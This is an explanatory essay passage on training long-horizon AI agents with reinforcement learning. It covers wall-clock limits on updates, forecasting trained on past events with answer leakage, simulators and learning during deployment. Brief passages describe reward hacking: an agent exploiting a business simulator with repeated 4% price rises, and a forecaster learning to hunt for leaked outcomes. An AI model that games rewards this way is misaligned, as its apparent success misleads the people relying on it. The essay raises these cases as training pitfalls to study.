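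*Darwin Mobile Agent* (2026) describes training an agent on phones that are only partly reset between episodes. Restoring a phone completely takes several minutes, so the system just returns to the home screen. Files and clipboard contents may survive into the next episode, and the researchers can't undo a post on social media at all. They regard this as useful practice for the real world, but it also affects the reward. If one episode has already set an alarm for seven o'clock, the agent may succeed at the same task in a later episode without setting one, and GRPO would credit whatever it did instead. The researchers therefore still restore the phones fully from time to time.

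An agent working through a stream of tasks must also drop one task when the next arrives, and ordinary reinforcement learning may make this harder. *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents* (2026) swapped an agent's task for another and measured how often the agent continued with actions that suited the old one. After training, Qwen3-4B did this more often in all three environments tested: ALFWorld, WebShop and ScienceWorld (a simulation of simple science experiments). It also gave less attention weight to the words of the task.

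A likely reason is that the task never changes within a training episode. Once the agent has taken a few steps, it can infer the task from its own actions and earn the reward without rereading the instructions. Adding a training objective based on altered tasks reduced the habit and raised success on unfamiliar tasks by 12.7 points in ALFWorld, 4.4 in ScienceWorld and 4.1 in WebShop.

Direct evidence on long sessions comes from finished models, so it shows how current agents behave but not which part of their training is responsible. Chen and colleagues' survey of long-horizon agents defines a session as a continuous period of interaction that may contain many episodes. In *Gaia2*, the environment changes by itself while the agent thinks, for example when a friend replies to a message. GPT-5 had the highest overall score, 42%, but failed on tasks with deadlines. Rewarding only correct answers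 doesn't favor faster thinking, but it is unknown whether this explains GPT-5's failures. Each *Gaia2* task starts from its own prepared state, so the benchmark doesn't test what happens when the effects of many tasks accumulate.

*LongDS-Bench (2026)* tests agents on data analyses in which each request builds on the results of earlier ones. Agents took fewer steps per request as the analysis went on, and so explored and checked less. Resetting the code environment once, partway through, helped when the agent had been getting fewer than 30% of the later requests right, and hurt when it had been getting more than 70% right. A reset removes both accumulated errors and useful results, so its value depends on how well the agent has maintained its state.

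*Is this machine playing?* (2026) describes coding agents that ran for tens of hours. After a few hours they became less active and often fell into idle loops, even though the software summarised the conversation whenever it grew too long. Restarting the session every hour helped. Five minutes before each restart, the agent received a message to update its memory files, which carried over to the next session. In the basic version of the experiment, the agents had no assigned goal, so their idling is weaker evidence of failure than idling in the middle of a job.

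Keeping everything from earlier tasks doesn't guarantee improvement either. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) compared five agents that kept their state across a series of research tasks with the same agents starting afresh on each task. All five made faster progress within a fixed budget when they kept their state, mainly because they reached a first valid solution sooner. Once the researchers excluded the time before that solution and compared equal numbers of attempts, only Claude Sonnet kept a clear advantage. No agent kept one when they also subtracted the first solution's score. Final results did not improve consistently. The agents seem to have learned how to get started in a familiar environment, but not how to search better afterwards.

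Researchers have begun to build tests and training methods for streams of tasks. *Towards Robust Long-Lived Agents* (2026) sets up 18 environments whose state persists. In one, the agent handles 16 consecutive requests to restore failed transactions with outside services, and must not carry out any transaction twice. *Connect the Dots* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2026) uses reinforcement learning to train models that solve a long sequence of tasks in one environment and keep updating what they know about it.

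Such training can reward behavior that training on single episodes can't, such as writing a note that only becomes useful five tasks later. This works only if the reward for writing the note includes the results of those later tasks. But if all sixteen tasks in the stream share one total reward, decisions in the first task also get credit or blame for everything that happens in the other fifteen. The stream then has the same credit assignment problem as one very long episode.

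## Can the method train for tasks that take weeks or months?

METR's time horizons measure how long tasks take a skilled person, but training also depends on how long an episode lasts in clock time. Suppose an agent works ten times as fast as a person on two projects, each containing 40 hours of human work. A software project would take it four hours. A sales campaign would still take three months if customers needed that long to decide, and a faster model wouldn't shorten the wait. Drug trials have the same limit because patients need time to respond.

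### Ninety updates in a row

CANOPY's run on AppWorld made 90 updates of 2,880 attempts each (259,200 episodes), at about 28 minutes per update. More processors would allow more attempts at once, but each update has to wait for its attempts to finish, and the next attempts should come from the updated model. With unlimited parallel copies, and ignoring the time for the updates themselves, 90 updates would take:

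| Clock time of one episode | 90 updates, each waiting for the last |
|---|---|
| 4 hours | 15 days |
| 12 hours | 45 days |
| 1 week | 90 weeks |
| 3 months | 22.5 years |

DeepSeek-R1-Zero's run had 10,400 steps, which would take about 200 years with week-long episodes.

Developers already avoid training on episodes much shorter than weeks or months. In *KLong*, Liu and colleagues call training on complete paper reproductions infeasible because one can take more than 12 hours, rewards are sparse, and credit assignment is unstable. Their fixed time limits made most attempts end at the same moment, which overloaded the judge and left the machines that generate attempts idle. They kept the machines busy by starting attempts for the next round early and carrying unfinished ones over.

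Overlapping episodes can save far more time. If a new batch starts every $s$ days and each episode lasts $d$ days, $U$ updates take

$$d + (U-1)\,s$$

days. With week-long episodes and a new batch every day, 90 updates take 96 days instead of 630. The price is 20,160 agents running at once and stale data, since each batch comes from a model about six updates old.

With three-month episodes, daily batches would finish in about six months, but all 90 batches would start before the first result arrived, so every attempt would come from the untrained model. Weekly batches would avoid this, but they would take about two years and the data would be about 12 updates old. It is uncertain how much using data this old would harm learning.

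### Verifiable but not repeatable

The podcast host Dwarkesh Patel argues in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (June 2026) that a domain has to be "grindable" as well as verifiable, meaning that many agents can attempt the same task in parallel, each in an identical copy of the environment. A thousand coding agents can each get a copy of the same repository, but Amazon would detect and block a thousand agents practising the same checkout on its website. Starting a business, winning a court case and running an election campaign are harder still. Someone can check the result, but nobody can repeat the task thousands of times with small changes to find out which action made the difference. Patel thinks this matters because models need far more examples than people do.

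GRPO's group baseline depends on repeated attempts at the same task. If 32 agents sold the same product to the same customers, they would take sales from one another, and their rewards would no longer be comparable. Other policy-gradient methods don't need repeated attempts. For example, PPO can use its critic to estimate a baseline for a single attempt at each of many different tasks. A domain is therefore hardest to train on when it has neither repeatable tasks nor many different ones.

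Patel's main evidence is computer use, where an agent operates ordinary software and websites. He says progress there has been much slower than in coding, even though success is often easy to check. He gives no figures and acknowledges other causes, such as a shortage of good visual data in pretraining and the space video takes up in a model's context.

Some training results fit Patel's argument. AppWorld replaces live services with copies of nine apps and about 100 simulated users, and CANOPY greatly improved a small model there. *Darwin Mobile Agent*, which describes training on phones, reports slow resets and posts that couldn't be undone. But AppWorld agents operate the apps through code, so they could also have improved because they never had to interpret a screen. Training agents on the screens of cloned apps would be a better test. If they improved as quickly as coding agents do, the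 difficulty of replaying tasks in live apps would probably be the main obstacle. Patel expects coding agents to become good enough to build such clones, after which computer use could advance quickly.

### Forecasting events that have already happened

Developers can avoid a long wait by using outcomes that are already known. A model's training text ends on a certain date, so a developer can ask the model to forecast a later event that has already happened, give it only news from before the event, and score the forecast at once.

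Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, trained a 14-billion-parameter model on 10,000 yes-or-no questions from Polymarket, a site where people bet on events, and 100,000 generated questions. The model read news headlines and gave a probability $p$. Its basic reward was

$$-(p-y)^2$$

where $y$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The squared error is the Brier score, for which lower is better and a forecast of 50% always earns 0.25. In the larger runs, the reward also included penalties for gibberish and missing explanations. On 1,265 later questions, the results were:

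| Forecaster | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.215 | 0.089 |
| Trained model, seven forecasts combined | 0.190 | 0.062 |
| OpenAI's o1 | 0.202 | 0.093 |
| Polymarket prices | 0.151 | 0.043 |

Calibration error measures the gap between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. The trained model beat o1 but remained well behind the market. A version trained only on the 10,000 real questions scored 0.199, so most of the lead over o1 came from the additional questions, from combining forecasts, or from both.

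Standard GRPO made the model overconfident. Suppose an event has a 90% chance of happening, and two attempts forecast 90% and 100%. The 100% forecast gets a slightly higher reward than the other if the event happens and a much lower one if it doesn't. Dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards hides this difference in size, giving the 100% forecast an advantage of +1 if the event happens and −1 if it doesn't. Its average advantage is then +0.8, even though the 90% forecast has the better expected score. Without the division, its average advantage is −0.005. In the experiment, removing the division cut the share of forecasts below 10% or above 90% from 39.3% to 7.9%.

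Later work used larger models and more research. Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events* (2026), a guest post by the forecasting company Mantic, describes training gpt-oss-120b on about 10,000 questions. With research prepared in advance and tools for building a forecast, training raised the model's score on questions from Metaculus, a forecasting site, from 38.6 to 45.8, marginally above the best general models. Always answering 50% would score 0, and perfect foresight would score 100. Without the research and tools, training raised the score by only 3 points.

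In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) made the search for evidence part of the training episode. Their agent had up to 10 turns to search, read and submit a probability for an event 7 to 90 days after the forecast date. Training took 33 updates, and waiting for real events before each update would have taken between eight months and eight years.

The trained agent narrowly beat Claude Opus 4.5 on 265 test questions, with a Brier score of 0.254 against 0.256 (lower is better). But always answering 50% would have scored 0.25, better than either model. Training more clearly improved calibration error, which fell from 0.185 to 0.128, and the share of questions the agent answered, which rose from 79% to nearly 100%. These results don't show that the agent became good at predicting uncertain events.

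### When the answer leaks

Training on past events works only if the agent can't find out what happened. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (El Lahib, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's date filter on 393 forecasting questions. For 41% of them, at least one page that was supposed to predate the question directly revealed the answer. One question asked about a North Korean missile launch in December 2023, and an article from 2016 had a list of related stories that mentioned the launch.

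On 93 questions with such leaks, a model had a Brier score of 0.108 when given the leaking pages and 0.242 when given only clean pages, about the same as with no pages. A leak during training would inflate the score and also teach the agent to look for leaks instead of weighing evidence. If, in one attempt of a group, the agent opens a page that reveals the result, it can forecast with near certainty and earn the highest reward. Training then reinforces the search that found the page.

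The question itself can also hint at the answer. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) generated about 52,000 questions from old news articles and used another model to remove such hints. Training without this step made the model worse at forecasting.

Other leaks remain even when every document is clean:

- **Memory.** If an event took place before the end of the model's training text, the model may simply remember it, as *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) explains.
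- **The choice of questions.** After a company closes, newspapers write less about it, so a system that generates questions from news asks about it less often. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) points out that the selection of questions can therefore reveal what happened.
- **Repetition.** Turtel and colleagues showed each question only once, in chronological order, because repeated passes taught the model the outcomes themselves.

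An agent trained under a strict filter may also learn to search less, because searching often fails. Afifi and colleagues' filter blocked betting sites and pages dated after the cut-off, and another model checked the rest. In one of their published episodes, the filter rejected the first two pages the agent tried to open.

A fixed archive offers more control than live search. *Forecast-Dojo* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) combines 1,568 past events with 18.8 million dated news articles, so an agent can revisit an event on successive dates and get its score immediately. So far, the team has used it to train a model only by imitation.

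Using unresolved questions prevents outcomes from leaking, but it again means waiting for the answers. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) keeps only questions that resolve after the agent has made its attempts or after training, and generates some with answers due in three to seven days. An answer that arrives after training ends can't serve as the reward, so training needs another signal, such as the rubric rewards in the paper's title. *FutureWorld* (2026) instead proposes training on a continuous stream of live questions and rewarding the agent when the outcomes arrive.

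Even without leaks, forecasting replaces only part of the training for long tasks, because it can teach an agent to judge distant consequences but not to manage a project as they unfold. One recorded outcome can score any number of forecasts because a forecast doesn't change the event. But a business decision changes what happens next, so if a company raised its price and lost customers, the records don't show what would have happened at the old price. The training episode is also short, at most ten turns for Afifi and colleagues' agent, even when the event is three months away.

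### Simulated businesses

A simulation can compute what would have happened at either price, which the records don't show. It can also run faster than real time. If a simulated year takes an hour, 90 updates take less than four days.

Some parts of a business are easy to simulate, such as the booking records and approval rules in Microsoft's *ThinkingBox*. Demand, competitors' reactions and employees' morale follow no explicit rules, so a developer has to guess how to simulate them.

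Suppose a simulator assumes that customers never leave over price increases of less than 5%. An agent can then raise the price by 4% every month and appear very profitable. This is reward hacking against the simulator, and more training would reinforce it. Testing the trained agent in a real business would expose the mistake, but the test would again take months.

An agent might also learn a simulator from its own experience and practise in it. Patel cites EfficientZero, which learns video games this way. For every step it takes in the real game, it takes many more in its own model of the game. Patel says it would probably beat a human beginner after both had played a new game for two hours. He calls the same idea for language models "dreaming" and considers it speculative, because the real world is much harder to simulate than a game.

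### Feedback from deployed products

A deployed product can supply real outcomes to train on without a simulator. According to Patel, the code editor Cursor continually trains its edit-suggestion model on whether users accept the suggestions. The model handles more than 400 million requests a day, which would be enough for about 139,000 updates at 2,880 attempts per update.

Cursor's users work on different tasks, so this is evidence that a system can learn without replay when it gets enough feedback across them. But users judge a single edit at a time, and almost immediately. A user may accept an edit that causes a failure three months later, and the edit still counts as a success. Waiting for such failures would bring back the delay and the problem of working out which of thousands of edits caused each one.

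Long projects also produce much less data. A company might give an agent 50 projects a year, each with different goals and colleagues. Patel notes that Cursor's model learns the same thing from all its users, and that he has not seen a deployed model learn different things for different users.

### One general agent, or one that keeps learning?

According to Patel, the large AI developers are betting on another approach. They train a model on millions of checkable tasks in thousands of environments and expect it to acquire general habits, such as recovering from errors and making progress when instructions are ambiguous. The model would then apply these habits to a project lasting months without having trained on one. It would learn the details of the job from the text in its context while its parameters stayed fixed.

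The case for this view is that expensive training happens once and billions of later sessions benefit from it. Slow domains would then need no training of their own, as long as the model learns quickly within a session. The rise in the time horizons METR measures is consistent with this, but it doesn't isolate the effect of outcome rewards. In the string-function experiments, practice on pairs of functions helped with chains of five. Liu and colleagues designed *KLong*'s training mainly for reproducing papers and report that the improvement carried over to four other benchmarks, but some of that transfer may come from KLong's imitation stage rather than from reinforcement learning.

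Patel doubts that such transfer extends far enough. He cites a remark by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that a model trained on short contexts may do worse on long ones. Patel takes this as a hint that training on short contexts doesn't fully prepare a model for long tasks, though he admits he may be reading too much into it. The remark is weak evidence about long projects, because an agent with a short context can work for months if it keeps good notes.

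Memory is a more concrete problem. Patel estimates that the stored context of Llama 3 70B, an older open model, grows by 320 kilobytes per token. At that rate, an agent that processed a million tokens a day would need 40 terabytes after 125 working days. Newer designs can store less. Written notes take almost no space, but Patel doubts that they can pass on a skill. He compares relying on them to teaching the saxophone by having each student try it once and write down what went wrong for the next beginner.

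He therefore wants models to update their parameters during deployment. One proposed method, on-policy self-distillation, uses the model at the end of a long session as a teacher. A copy without the session's text learns to assign similar probabilities to each token, and so picks up some of what the model learned during the session. The method needs no verifier and gives a training signal at every token. But if the model learned the wrong things during the session, the copy will learn them too.

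Patel imagines that by the end of 2027 an agent might work with someone for a week and learn from the session if the person gives it a thumbs up. That approval is an outcome reward, so if the person approves a report with a hidden error, training may reinforce whatever caused the error.

The two positions overlap, because Patel agrees that training on checkable tasks makes an agent competent enough to start real work. They disagree about whether it can then master a slow domain with fixed parameters. Two experiments could help to settle this:

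- **Vary the training tasks.** Developers could train copies of one model on 10, 100 and 1,000 kinds of short task with the same total computation, then give them real three-month projects of a kind that none had practised. If success on the projects kept rising with variety, that would support the developers' bet. If it levelled off while scores on new short tasks continued to rise, Patel's view would become more likely.
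- **Vary what the agent keeps.** In a long series of real jobs, one version could start each job afresh, another could keep its context and notes, and a third could also update its parameters. If the third improved much more than the second, learning during deployment would matter. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* compared only the first two conditions.

These tests would be expensive, because reliably detecting a rise in success from 50% to 60% takes roughly 400 projects per version. But the projects in the first experiment could all run at the same time, because a test needs no updates between them. The experiment would finish three months after the short-task training, whereas 90 successive updates on episodes of the same length would take more than 22 years.
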